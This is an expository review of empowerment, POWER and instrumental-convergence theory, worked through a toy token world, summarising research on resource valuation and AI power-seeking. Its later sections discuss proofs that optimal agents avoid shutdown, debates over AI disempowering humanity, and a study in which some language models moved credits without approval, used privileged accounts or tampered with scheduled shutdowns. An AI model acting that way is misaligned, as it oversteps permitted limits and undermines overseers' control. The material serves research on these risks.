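Empowerment and the price disagree because empowerment counts every new bundle equally, while the price depends only on the best one. An eleventh dax makes six new bundles possible, all with eleven products, ranging from 11 blicks and no tomas to 6 blicks and 5 tomas. Only the last of these beats the old best score of 42 points, with 43. A seventeenth fep makes two new bundles possible, and both beat the old best, with 44 and 43 points.

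Both answers can be right. An agent that knows it wants points should use the prices, but one that has no idea what it will want has some reason to prefer the dax. Kreps's model of flexibility lies between these cases. Like empowerment, it values having options, but it weights them by how much the agent would benefit from each.

However, empowerment is a poor guide to using the pile. Making a single blick rules out the nine bundles that contain none, which reduces the possible results from 60 to 51. An agent that always moved to the state with the highest empowerment would therefore leave its dax and fep untouched. Ji and colleagues compare such an agent to a hiker who climbs to a peak from which many trails descend and then stays there. They distinguish potential empowerment, the maximum an agent could achieve, from effective empowerment, the information that its actual behaviour carries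 into the future. The hiker has effective empowerment only by setting off down different trails.

### Influence over things nobody wants

The main objection to empowerment is that it rewards control over anything, whether or not that control is useful. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this. If an animal living in complete darkness can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, selecting for empowerment will preserve both the flash and the eyes, even if the flash doesn't benefit the animal.

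Wugs do the same in the token world. No recipe uses them, but suppose the agent can set them out in four arrangements that it can tell apart. Each of the 60 bundles can now occur with any of the four arrangements, giving 240 final states and two more bits of empowerment. By comparison, with 16 fep, even an unlimited supply of dax would raise the number of bundles only to 81, a gain of 0.43 bits.

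An agent that traded by empowerment would make bad deals. It would be willing to give up as many as six of its ten dax for the wugs, which are useless tokens. Trading away six would leave it with 4 dax and 16 fep, enough to make 15 different bundles, and the wugs would bring its number of possible results back to 60. That trade would cut the best score it could reach from 42 points to 20.

Whether this is a mistake depends on which goals the agent might later have. Ji and colleagues proved that empowerment helps with unknown goals if the agent learns a set of skills before it discovers the reward, and the reward for each state is drawn independently from the same bell curve centred on zero. If the agent then uses whichever skill suits the reward best, its average reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information that its skills carry about where it ends up. Under these assumptions, it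 is right to value the wugs at two bits, because a reward for a neat row of wugs is as likely as a reward for ten blicks.

Without that assumption, an agent's empowerment can be arbitrarily large while the benefit is close to zero, because rewards may tend to depend on things the agent can't influence. Even when rewards are spread evenly, the guarantee sets only a minimum benefit, and a state with higher empowerment isn't always better. Ji and colleagues compare a state from which the agent can reliably reach either of two places with one from which it can aim at three but sometimes lands in the wrong one. The first state has higher empowerment but a lower average reward.

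### Choosing what to observe and how far ahead

One way to deal with the wugs is to leave them out of the agent's observations, because empowerment only counts differences that the agent can detect. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a box in the middle of a grid. If the agent can push the box but not perceive it, the box has no effect on the agent's empowerment. If the agent can also perceive the box, its empowerment is higher near the box, even though its actions have the same effects.

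Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, build the choice of sensors into the formula, using a matrix that selects which parts of the future state count, and stress that this choice matters. In earlier work by other researchers, simulated animals that maximised the number of different views they could reach formed a single flock. When Shah and colleagues had 125 agents maximise their own control over their future states, the flock split into two bands heading in opposite directions. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sensors.

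Ignoring wug arrangements would bring the agent back to 60 results. But the obvious reason to ignore them is that wugs are useless, which is what the agent was trying to find out. The person who designs the sensors could supply the answer, but then the agent wouldn't have inferred it. And if wugs later turned out to be money, an agent that ignored their arrangements would miss the evidence.

The horizon, or how many steps ahead the agent looks, matters at least as much. Suppose each action in the token world makes one blick, one toma or nothing. With only ten actions, an eleventh dax adds no bits because the agent has no time to use it. A seventeenth fep still adds 0.047 bits because it lets the agent make a toma instead of a blick. With eleven actions, the extra dax adds 0.137 bits and becomes more valuable than the extra fep.

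Looking as far ahead as possible doesn't always solve this. In a maze where the agent can get from anywhere to anywhere, a very long horizon gives every square the same empowerment. The same thing happens if the agent remembers every action it has taken, because then every action sequence has a different result. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods": to beings who can do and see everything, no place is better than any other. Empowerment can therefore rank places only for an agent with limits, and its definition doesn't specify how tight those limits should be.

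### Counting goals instead of states

A more direct remedy is to count the goals an agent can reach. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, study a robot that helps a person without knowing what the person wants. They start from a measure by Heitzig and Potham, which takes a list of candidate goals and asks how likely the person would be to attain each one if they tried. If C(g) is that probability for goal g, the person's power is

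$\log_2 \sum_{g} C(g)^{\zeta},$

where a larger exponent ζ gives more weight to goals the person can reach reliably.

Their example is a larger version of the one with the wugs. A person has three moves and might have any of four goals. The robot can give them a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals. At each move they can flip one switch or do nothing, so there are 512 possible histories and their empowerment is 9 bits. Alternatively, the robot can freeze the board and let them pursue their goals. They can then reach one of the four goals on one of the three moves, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories and 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore give them the board, and they would reach none of their goals, even though they could reach any of the four with certainty if the board were frozen.

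Goal revelation, which lies between empowerment and attainment, is the mutual information between the person's goal and what then happens, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that it can never exceed empowerment, and that being able to attain many distinct goals guarantees a minimum amount of it. But high empowerment does not guarantee revelation, since the switchboard gives high empowerment and reveals nothing about the goal. Nor does revelation guarantee attainment. In their example, a device with two settings delivers what the person wants 90% of the time. If someone swaps the wires, the result still reveals 0.9 bits about the person's goal, but the person never gets what they want.

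These examples are built to make the measures diverge, so the paper also includes 50,000 randomly generated states in which every possible outcome is a candidate goal and no wires are crossed. Across these states the measures are positively correlated, but the state with the most empowerment in an environment also has the most goal revelation only 57.8% of the time.

Counting achievable goals excludes the wugs, provided that no listed goal involves them, but the result depends on which goals are listed. If the list contains two goals, eleven blicks and nine tomas, neither is possible with 10 dax and 16 fep. Adding one dax makes the eleven blicks possible. Adding one fep makes neither goal possible, but adding two makes the nine tomas possible. If the list contained only the nine tomas, the extra dax would be worthless. Someone still has to choose the goals, and an agent new to an environment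 has little information for choosing them.

### Measuring it in language model agents

All of these calculations require telling when two states are the same. A language model agent that browses the web sees pages of text, and text can describe the same situation in many ways. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, avoid this problem by estimating effective empowerment from records of what agents did.

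Their method, EELMA, first turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, using a language model that gives similar texts similar numbers. It then trains networks to pick out the observation that came later in the same record from observations taken from other records. One version of the task provides only the current observation, and another also provides the action. If knowing the action makes the later observation much easier to pick out, the action had a large influence on it. EELMA estimates effective empowerment as the difference between the scores on the two versions, averaged over many moments. The estimate uses no goals or rewards, although the researchers gave the agents different goals so that their behaviour would vary. An agent that always made the same move in the same situation would have an effective empowerment of zero, even if that move was a good one.

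Song and colleagues tested the method on text versions of a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between rods, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between the estimated and true values was 0.80 to 0.94, where 1 means identical orderings. They then tested it on WebArena, a set of imitation websites where agents carry out tasks. In three of its four domains, models with higher estimated empowerment also earned more reward, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. These correlations are based on only four models, including GPT-4o and o3, which newer systems have since overtaken.

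The exceptions resemble the wugs. In the shopping domain, empowerment didn't predict reward, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. On the imitation Reddit, one of Alibaba's Qwen models had fairly high empowerment but did badly because it went to real websites in 40% of its runs. In the retail tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test, small models invented invalid commands and received many different error messages. Because their actions had varied and traceable effects, they had higher empowerment than the larger model, although none of the models completed more than 7% of the tasks.

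In one experiment, EELMA came close to identifying a resource. Song and colleagues modified a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and log in before it could do anything else. GPT-4o with a short memory managed this in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid credentials had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, and typing invalid ones had −0.09. (The estimate can be negative, although true empowerment can't.) A password is valuable only because of what it opens, and EELMA identified the step where it was used without any label for logging in. But EELMA is the researchers' software and had many records of what happens after a login, so its estimates don't show whether GPT-4o recognised the password as valuable when it first saw it. Even if GPT-4o did, the word "password" would have helped.

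### Valuing pieces of a model

An agent that has to build its own model of the rules faces a related choice about which pieces of knowledge to keep. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) apply empowerment to this choice in *What Is Worth Representing?*. Their representational empowerment assigns value to pieces of the agent's model, such as the recipe for a toma, rather than to objects in the world, such as dax.

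In their definition, changes to the agent's own model replace actions, and the models it could end up with replace future observations. If Z is the agent's current model together with its library of reusable pieces, and U is a sequence of edits that add, remove or refine pieces, representational empowerment is

$\max_{p(u)} I(U; Z_T \mid Z_0 = z).$

Taken literally, this would count any two models as different even if they led to the same behaviour, which is the wug problem again. To avoid it, Dai and colleagues compare models by the goals an agent can achieve when it plans with them. If it can't list every goal, it scores a candidate piece σ on a sample of goals W that are currently out of reach and that σ might unlock:

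$\hat V(\sigma) = q(\sigma) \sum_{g \in W} \big[\hat p(g \mid M \cup \{\sigma\}) - \hat p(g \mid M)\big] - \lambda c_\sigma.$

Here q is an estimate of whether the piece is valid, each p̂ is the success rate on goal g with or without the piece in the model M, and the last term is a penalty for keeping it. Suppose an agent knows only the recipe for blicks, and its sampled goals are one toma, eight tomas, and four blicks with six tomas. Adding a correct recipe for tomas raises its success on all three from 0 to 1. With a penalty of 0.5, the recipe scores 2.5. The colour of the wugs doesn't help with any of the goals, so it scores −0.5.

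In one study, 70 people changed the temperature, colour or weight of flasks to find out how the flasks affected one another. Before each step they chose how finely to observe the results, and finer readings were noisier. The medium setting gave enough detail to reach the goals, and people chose it 43% of the time overall, rising from 35% to 46% over the tasks. Representational empowerment predicted these choices better than the alternatives tested, including how much each reading would reduce uncertainty. Ordinary empowerment was better at predicting which flask people would change. People who used the medium setting more also reached more goals, but the correlation was weak (0.24) and doesn't establish which caused which.

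Simulated agents allowed a cleaner comparison because the researchers could control how each agent chose. The best agents used representational empowerment to set the level of detail and ordinary empowerment to pick experiments. On new tasks, they scored 0.70 out of 1 for recovering the true causal links. Choosing the level of detail at random lowered the score to 0.38, while choosing experiments at random lowered it only to 0.51. The method chose the fine setting 97% of the time when fine readings were the most reliable, and 91% of the time when coarse readings were, because an agent with 1,000 experiments can average out the noise. With only 20 experiments, it mostly switched to coarse.

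The last experiment comes closest to an agent learning about an unfamiliar world. In two kinds of grid game, BabyAI and a version of Zelda, a language model proposed concepts and action rules for a planner to use. The full system kept only the proposals that scored well, while a comparison version, called the Hoarder, kept every proposal that worked reliably. On levels held back for testing, the full system succeeded 47% of the time in BabyAI and 48% in Zelda, against 3% and 6% for the Hoarder. Selection therefore accounts for most of the success, though the results come from only three runs per game and Dai and colleagues call them preliminary.

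The system kept several rules, including one for getting a key and then proceeding. It threw out a rule for picking up an object at one particular position, although that rule had worked. An agent could use the knowledge that keys let it proceed to work out what a key is worth. The experiment didn't test whether the system would do this, or whether it would stop collecting keys once every door was open.

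The scores also depend on the goals the agent practises on. One BabyAI test asked for two pairs of objects to be placed side by side, and the system succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model had only proposed practice goals about single objects or the agent itself, so the concept of "next to" did not make any practice goal achievable and earned no score. Similarly, an agent in the token world that practised only on making blicks would discard a working recipe for tomas.

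## What is useful for most goals: formal accounts of instrumental convergence

Measuring a position by the goals an agent could reach from it leaves open which goals to count. One response is to look for things that would help with nearly any goal. As Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recount in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that most highly capable AI systems would have reasons to preserve themselves, keep their goals unchanged and gather resources. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

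The instrumental convergence thesis combines a claim about what is useful with a claim about what agents will do. An agent must recognise that something is useful before it can pursue it for that reason. Someone who throws away a winning lottery ticket, for example, has failed to recognise something useful for many goals. Recognition doesn't guarantee pursuit, since a monk may know exactly what money can buy and still not pursue it. The mathematical versions of the thesis cover usefulness and the choices of a perfect planner, but not recognition, because they assume the agent has a complete description of its environment.

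### Resources as things that open up actions

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions, each with its own state. At every step, the agent takes an action in each region. It also allocates a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it assigns to a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

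A resource in this model is anything that makes actions available, such as energy, matter, or a technology the agent needs to turn one material into another. Regions affect one another only through the shared pool of resources, so the model can describe an agent that cares about its workshop and not about the meadow outside, but might still want resources from the meadow.

The main theorem concerns what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a series of actions in one region that gives back everything it borrows and produces something extra. (They suggest solar panels as an example, because panels eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Their formal definition is stricter because it requires every step to return what it used.) Suppose the meadow offers a cheap lunch, the agent can borrow what it needs without disrupting its plans elsewhere, and the proceeds would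 let it do better in the workshop than it otherwise could. Then every optimal strategy takes something from the meadow. The proof compares any strategy that takes nothing from the meadow with one that takes the lunch and uses it in the workshop. The second strategy is better because it improves the workshop and the agent is indifferent to what happens to the meadow.

The result also holds for an agent that cares a little about the meadow, as long as the gain in the workshop is larger than the most the meadow's state could matter to it. Suppose the workshop holds 10 dax and 16 fep, a blick scores 3 and a toma scores 5, and another dax is lying in the meadow. Taking it raises the best possible score from 42 to 43. An agent that values an undisturbed meadow at half a point will take the dax, but one that values it at two points will leave it. If the workshop already has 20 dax, another adds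 nothing, and taking it is just one of several equally good strategies. The theorem therefore applies to a single item when the item's marginal value is positive.

In their worked example, everything consists of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to get a unit of energy, which leaves the bit permanently useless, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight, it burns all or all but one of the bits there, provided that the other regions start with enough 0s to flip. Although every bit yields the same energy, the agent loses more by burning some bits than others. It would rather burn a 0 in a region it cares about than a 1 in a region it cares about less, because the 0 scores nothing as it stands.

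Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient. The modeller also decides in advance which items count as resources and which actions each one makes possible. The theorem therefore explains why a perfect planner would take a dax from the meadow, but not how an ordinary agent would discover that dax are useful.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, do without a separate pool of resources. They work with a Markov decision process whose rewards are unknown, and measure how good each state would be for an agent on average, over a distribution of possible reward functions:

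$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \dfrac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$

Here $V^*_R$ is the largest total discounted reward the agent could collect from state $s$ onwards if its reward function were $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front rescales the result so that a reward of 1 at every later step gives a total of 1, whatever the discount factor.

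In the simplest case, the agent can move in one step to any of k outcomes and must then stay there. Each outcome has an independent reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The agent should go to the outcome with the highest reward, M, and collect M at every later step. Those rewards add up to Mγ/(1−γ), which the fraction in front turns back into M. All k rewards fall below x with probability $x^k$, so

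$\text{POWER} = \mathbb{E}[M] = \int_0^1 (1 - x^k)\,dx = \dfrac{k}{k+1}.$

This agrees with the two examples of this kind that Turner and colleagues work out. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, and a state from which it can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a POWER of 2/3. They also consider a state with a neighbour that always sends the agent straight back, so the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step. The POWER of the original state lies between 1/2 and 2/3, and is close to 7/12 for a very patient agent.

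Additional outcomes soon add little to POWER. The second adds 1/6, and the tenth adds only 1/110. Empowerment in the same situation would be log₂ k bits for k outcomes, which grows without limit as k increases.

In the token world, however, POWER and empowerment give almost the same exchange rate between dax and fep if every bundle of products has an independent uniform reward and the agent can make any feasible bundle in one step. An extra dax raises the number of possible bundles from 60 to 66 and an extra fep raises it to 62, so a dax adds 2.8 times as much POWER as a fep. Being able to arrange the wugs in four ways would add more than eight times as much POWER as the extra dax. POWER therefore overvalues wugs just as empowerment does, unless the reward distribution contains some information about which differences matter.

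### What "most reward functions" means

Turner and colleagues also wanted a result that didn't depend on choosing a distribution. Suppose that going left at a fork leads to outcome A, and going right leads to a choice between B and C. Any three different rewards can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. A gets the highest reward in two of them, so going right is better in the other four. When they write that something holds for most reward functions, they mean that it holds under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as the reverse does, whatever rewards they start with.

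In this example, swapping the labels A and B turns the only option on the left into one of the options on the right. If a reward function favours going left, swapping its rewards for A and B therefore produces one that favours going right. Different reward functions produce different partners, so at least as many reward functions favour going right as favour going left. The same argument works in larger environments whenever some set of swaps turns every option on one side into an option on the other, and the agent can reach those options only through the fork.

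Turner and colleagues model shutdown as a state with no exit. Most environments contain many other states where an agent could end up, so most reward functions usually favour avoiding shutdown. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the game ends if a ghost catches the player. Turner and colleagues proved that, for most reward functions, an agent maximising its long-run average reward would avoid immediate capture, even though few of those functions resemble the game's real scoring.

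The resource that is better for more goals can still be worse for a particular one. Suppose an agent with 10 dax and 16 fep can have one more of either. It can already make 60 bundles of blicks and tomas. The extra dax would add six others, and the extra fep would add two. If all 68 bundles have different rewards, the best one is among the original 60 in 88% of the ways to reassign those rewards among the bundles, and then the extra item makes no difference. The dax is better in 9% and the fep in 3%. But an agent that gets 3 points for a blick and 5 for a toma should take the fep, which raises its best score to 44, while the dax would raise it only to 43. Most of the reassigned goals are strange, such as strongly preferring exactly seven blicks and two tomas to any other bundle.

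Turner and colleagues point out several other limits. Their theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe fully, and irregular randomness can break the exact copies that the proofs need. The theorems count reward functions equally, although designers are more likely to choose some than others. POWER also depends on the distribution over reward functions. If the only possible reward were for being shut down, shutdown would have the highest POWER. An action that leads to more POWER can also be the wrong choice for most reward functions, because POWER is an average and a few very large gains can raise it.

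They conjectured, but didn't prove, that patient agents tend to accumulate resources. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) later extended the theorems beyond optimal policies to many retargetable decision procedures. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if changing its parameters can direct it to different outcomes. Turner argues that useful methods of training AI are often retargetable.

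### Averaging over plausible goals

An agent may know enough about its possible goals to rule out the strange ones. Suppose it will get 5 points for each toma, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets 3 or 4 for each blick. It can wait for the result before making anything. If one action turns the pile into a finished bundle, and the agent then receives the bundle's score at every later step, the POWER of the pile is the average of the best scores under the two coin results. With 10 dax and 16 fep, that is (42 + 46)/2 = 44. Another dax raises it to 46 and another fep raises it to 45.5, so a dax is worth 2 points and a fep 1.5.

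These are the averages of the shadow prices under the two goals. Kreps's formula for the value of flexibility has the same structure, with future tastes in place of reward functions. The table shows what happens when the two goals aren't equally likely.

| Chance that a blick scores 3 (otherwise 4) | Value of a dax | Value of a fep | Dax per fep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
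| 50% | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| 0% | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

Both items are resources in every row, but the agent should require more than one dax per fep in the first two rows and accept less in the others. Averaging the exchange rates of 2 and 0.33 gives 1.17, but the correct rate for a fair coin is 0.75.

The units of the scores matter too. An agent that gets 40 points for a blick and 50 for a toma should behave the same as one that gets 4 and 5. But if the coin toss decides whether the scores are 3 and 5 or 40 and 50, the average value of a dax becomes 15.5 and that of a fep becomes 6, which changes the exchange rate from 0.75 to 0.39 dax per fep. To average over goals, the agent needs to know how likely each goal is and how much success under one is worth relative to success under another.

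A third possible goal gives the agent one point for each wug it hoards and nothing for blicks or tomas. If this is as likely as each of the other two goals, a dax is worth 1.33 points, a fep 1 and a wug 0.33. Wugs aren't a resource for an agent that wants them as a final goal. But an agent that doesn't yet know its goal has reason to keep a few as a means to doing well if hoarding turns out to be what counts. A broad enough set of goals makes almost anything a resource in this sense, including pebbles and used tickets. An agent therefore learns little from knowing that something is useful for many goals unless it also has some idea of which goals are likely.

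### Grades of convergence

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to assume as little as possible about goals. In the model, an agent moves through a decision tree, a series of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. At each position in the tree, the agent has a set of lotteries, which are the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no utility function, and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes.

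Tarsney then asks which rankings of positions would predict such an agent's choices. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the higher position, and absolutely convergent if the agent always chooses the higher position with probability 1.

One natural ranking puts a position above another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Tarsney proved that this ranking is strictly convergent, since extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off and some agents will prefer one of them. Strict convergence can be very slight, though. In the token world, a free fep increases the number of possible bundles from 60 to 62. If the agent has a single favourite among the 62, there is a 3.2% chance that it needs the fep. Otherwise the agent is indifferent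 and tosses a coin, so overall it accepts the fep 51.6% of the time.

Absolute convergence requires the new lotteries to extend the old ones in every direction, so that whatever the agent could bring about before, it can now shift a little more probability from any outcome to any other. An extra fep fails this test because an agent that wants ten blicks could already make them with certainty. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power might pass, because they make an agent more likely to succeed at whatever it tries. But he calls the link tenuous, because assuming that a generic resource helps with any goal takes "quite a bit of idealization". Money, for example, doesn't help an agent that is already certain to get what it most wants, or that wants something that isn't for sale.

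Few real choices add lotteries without taking any away, so Tarsney also compares positions that lead to different outcomes. Suppose one position contains a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, plus something more. Ranking the larger position higher is then only weakly convergent, because the addition may appeal only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway. If the larger position extends the copy in every direction, the ranking is strictly convergent again.

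No ranking of this sort can cover every pair of positions. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other three are equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, and the others have a probability of 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one gets an expected utility of 1 in the first position and 5/6 in the second. An agent that wants only one outcome gets 1/3 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Which position is useful for more goals depends on whether agents tend to be easy or hard to please, which Tarsney's assumptions don't specify. This is a problem for inferring exchange rates, which requires comparing items that help with different things.

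Tarsney also argues that knowledge is useful for most goals, since an agent can always ignore information that it gave up nothing to get. Whatever its goal, a newcomer to the token world would have good reason to try out combinations if it could do so without using up its dax. More generally, Tarsney expects instrumental convergence to predict the most about agents with a real chance of near-total control, which would help with almost any goal, and less about agents that must compete with many others and take large risks to gain anything.

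### From useful to pursued

Bostrom's critics have questioned nearly every step in the argument from what is useful to how an AI will behave. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, accepts that more resources or power would often be valuable but thinks that some definitions make this trivial. If power means being able to pursue one's goals at no cost, it is useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and nobody expects intelligent machines to collect those. Tarsney replies that even the elementary results have consequences, because an agent that is sure to benefit from a better position will not only accept it when offered but also take some small risk to reach it.

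Gallow's main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow won't try to become one because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, an agent that only wants to deliver milk as soon as possible shouldn't stop to gather resources on the way. Some people reply that acquiring resources would have far fewer drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is whatever an agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the agent's desires, which the argument for instrumental convergence was supposed to leave open.

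Gallow then assigns random desires to an agent and looks for choices it makes more often than chance would predict. The agent tends to leave less to luck, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later, but Gallow finds no general tendency to acquire resources. This conflicts less with Tarsney than it may seem, because picking up a dax does keep more choices open if the agent gives up nothing to get it. If picking it up takes an afternoon, the agent gives up whatever else it could have done in that time, and neither account predicts its decision without more information about its desires.

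Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, considers probability-based and fit-based theories of what it means to promote a goal, and concludes that both undermine the argument that convergence makes AI dangerous. On a probability-based theory, whether an action promotes a goal depends on the alternative it is compared with. In the token world, picking up a fep makes eight tomas more likely than dropping one would, but perhaps less likely than picking up a dax would. Defenders of the formal accounts can reply that these accounts don't need a theory of promotion, because they compare the best results the agent could get from each available action. This comparison is enough to define a marginal value for a given goal, but it doesn't show that the value is high for most goals.

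Another possible objection is that what holds for most possible goals may not hold for the goals agents will actually have. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding more crimes to the person's options increases the number of ways to reassign the values so that they favour crime, but it doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

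Thorstad makes a related point with an imaginary Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. Replacing the shutdown state with a large enough Dreamland would reverse the result, making it optimal to enter under most reward functions. If agents would in fact enter, a Dreamland could make dangerous agents harmless. If they wouldn't, because they would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states isn't a good way to predict whether they would avoid shutdown either. The arrangements of wugs raise the same problem on a smaller scale.

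The best reply to both examples is that training can produce many different goals, which makes Turner's results on retargetable procedures relevant. But training doesn't produce all of them equally often. Turner and colleagues concede that designers try to specify good reward functions, but add that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. How often training produces goals that encourage such power-seeking is an empirical question and can't be determined from their theorems.

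Thorstad expects systems to learn fewer wrong goals as they become more capable, and notes that any current language model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore the chests they open. Avoiding the mistake is harder than explaining it, though, and the small OpenAI model that Arghal and colleagues tested still picked up a useless key in 17% of runs.

Thorstad's last distinction is between degrees of power-seeking. Most people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. The argument that AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on agents pursuing power to that extreme, and Thorstad finds that neither the theorems nor the informal arguments establish that they would. This question is separate from whether AI systems can identify resources, because an agent could correctly work out what everything in its environment is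 worth and still refuse to take most of it.

### Evidence on pursuit

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some direct evidence about whether language models pursue instrumental goals. The researchers gave ten models seven tasks on simulated work computers. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which was usually against the rules. In one task, the model had to keep a cloud service running despite a shortage of credits, and the shortcut was to move credits from another team without the required approval. Other shortcuts involved using a more privileged account or tampering with a scheduled shutdown. The researchers varied conditions such as the stakes, whether the shortcut was allowed and whether the official procedure worked. Each model attempted eight versions of each task three times, for a total of 1,680 runs.

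The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Making the official procedure impossible to complete had the largest effect, raising the number from 4 of 210 runs to 37. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference overall.

One comparison changed only whether the shortcut was useful. The rules allowed it in both conditions, and the models took it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't. The models were therefore responding to usefulness and not just doing whatever was allowed. However, each run had a single assigned goal, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would pursue the same things for many different goals.

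The models also did not have to discover what counted as a resource. Credits and computing quotas are familiar from ordinary text, and the simulated computers came with documents and tools that explained how they worked. When the official procedure left the cloud service 500 credits short, both models identified what was missing. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

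## Whether a resource can be identified without knowing the goal

The calculations so far have started from a goal, or a list of possible goals, and worked out what would help. A well-known argument about rationality instead assumes that the agent wants some resource, such as money, and works out the agent's goals from what it will spend that resource on. Someone who knew neither the goals nor the resources couldn't use either method.

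### The measuring stick problem

Suppose a customer will pay a dollar to switch from a pepperoni pizza to a mushroom one, another dollar to switch from mushroom to anchovy, and a third to switch back to pepperoni. After three trades the customer has the original pizza and three dollars less. The customer can avoid such losses by ranking the toppings in a consistent order and paying only to move up it. Numbering the toppings in that order gives a utility function. More advanced versions of this argument, known as coherence theorems, also cover uncertainty and learning.

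AI alignment researcher John Wentworth discusses this argument in his series of posts *Basic Foundations for Agent Models*. The argument depends on two properties of money: amounts spent on separate decisions add up, and more money is better if nothing else changes. Without them, we couldn't say the three trades were a mistake, since the customer may enjoy swapping pizzas or want to be poorer. Some utility function fits any behaviour, even a rock's, if we suppose that the rock wants to do whatever it does. Wentworth therefore calls money a measuring stick of utility. One reader objected that circular preferences are inconsistent whether or not they cost anything, and another asked why a cycle that costs nothing would be a problem.

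Wentworth then asks how we would recognise a measuring stick if we didn't already think of it as a resource. What program could find all the resources in a simulation of a world with strange physics? Wentworth wants an answer that follows from the physics, without assumptions about agents. An observer could then use the resources to find out which parts of the simulation are agents and what they want.

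The two properties of money, that amounts add and that more is better, aren't enough to identify a resource without knowing the goal. In the token world, ten wugs and five wugs make fifteen, and having more of them does no harm. Wugs therefore qualify if "more is better" means only that more is never worse. If it means that more is strictly better, wugs fail, but so does the seventeenth fep for an agent that has ten dax and wants blicks. Another reader suggested also requiring that the agent can trade the item for things it cares about. This would exclude wugs as long as nobody accepted them in trade, but the observer would have to know what the agent cares about.

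### Looking for what survives over a distance

Wentworth's own attempt begins by excluding the rock, because it counts something as an agent only if it steers things far away from itself, with many causal steps in between. Someone planning a party, for example, acts days before it happens, and most details of those actions, such as the exact finger movements used to type an invitation, make no difference by the time of the party. According to Wentworth's Telephone Theorem, as information passes along an endless chain of causes, each part of it is either preserved perfectly or lost completely, so very distant things affect each other only through the information that survives.

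The follow-up post, *Distributed Decisions*, applies this idea to resources. A cashier in New York State doesn't need to know how one station on the company's assembly line in Shenzhen works. But if that station starts spending ten cents more per item, the cashier must charge about ten cents more. If the line stops for a day and makes 10,000 fewer items, the company's cashiers must sell 10,000 fewer. Wentworth proposes that resources are, roughly, quantities like these dollars and items, which connect otherwise separate decisions. An observer could in principle find them from the physics.

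If one worker uses a pile of tokens in the morning and another uses what remains in the afternoon, the second worker needs to know how many dax and fep are left but not the order in which the first worker made things. So far, the proposal picks out the right items. But the number of wugs also carries over to the afternoon, and the first worker can change it by throwing some away. To exclude wugs, the observer must work out which quantities matter to the second worker's decisions, which depends on what the second worker wants.

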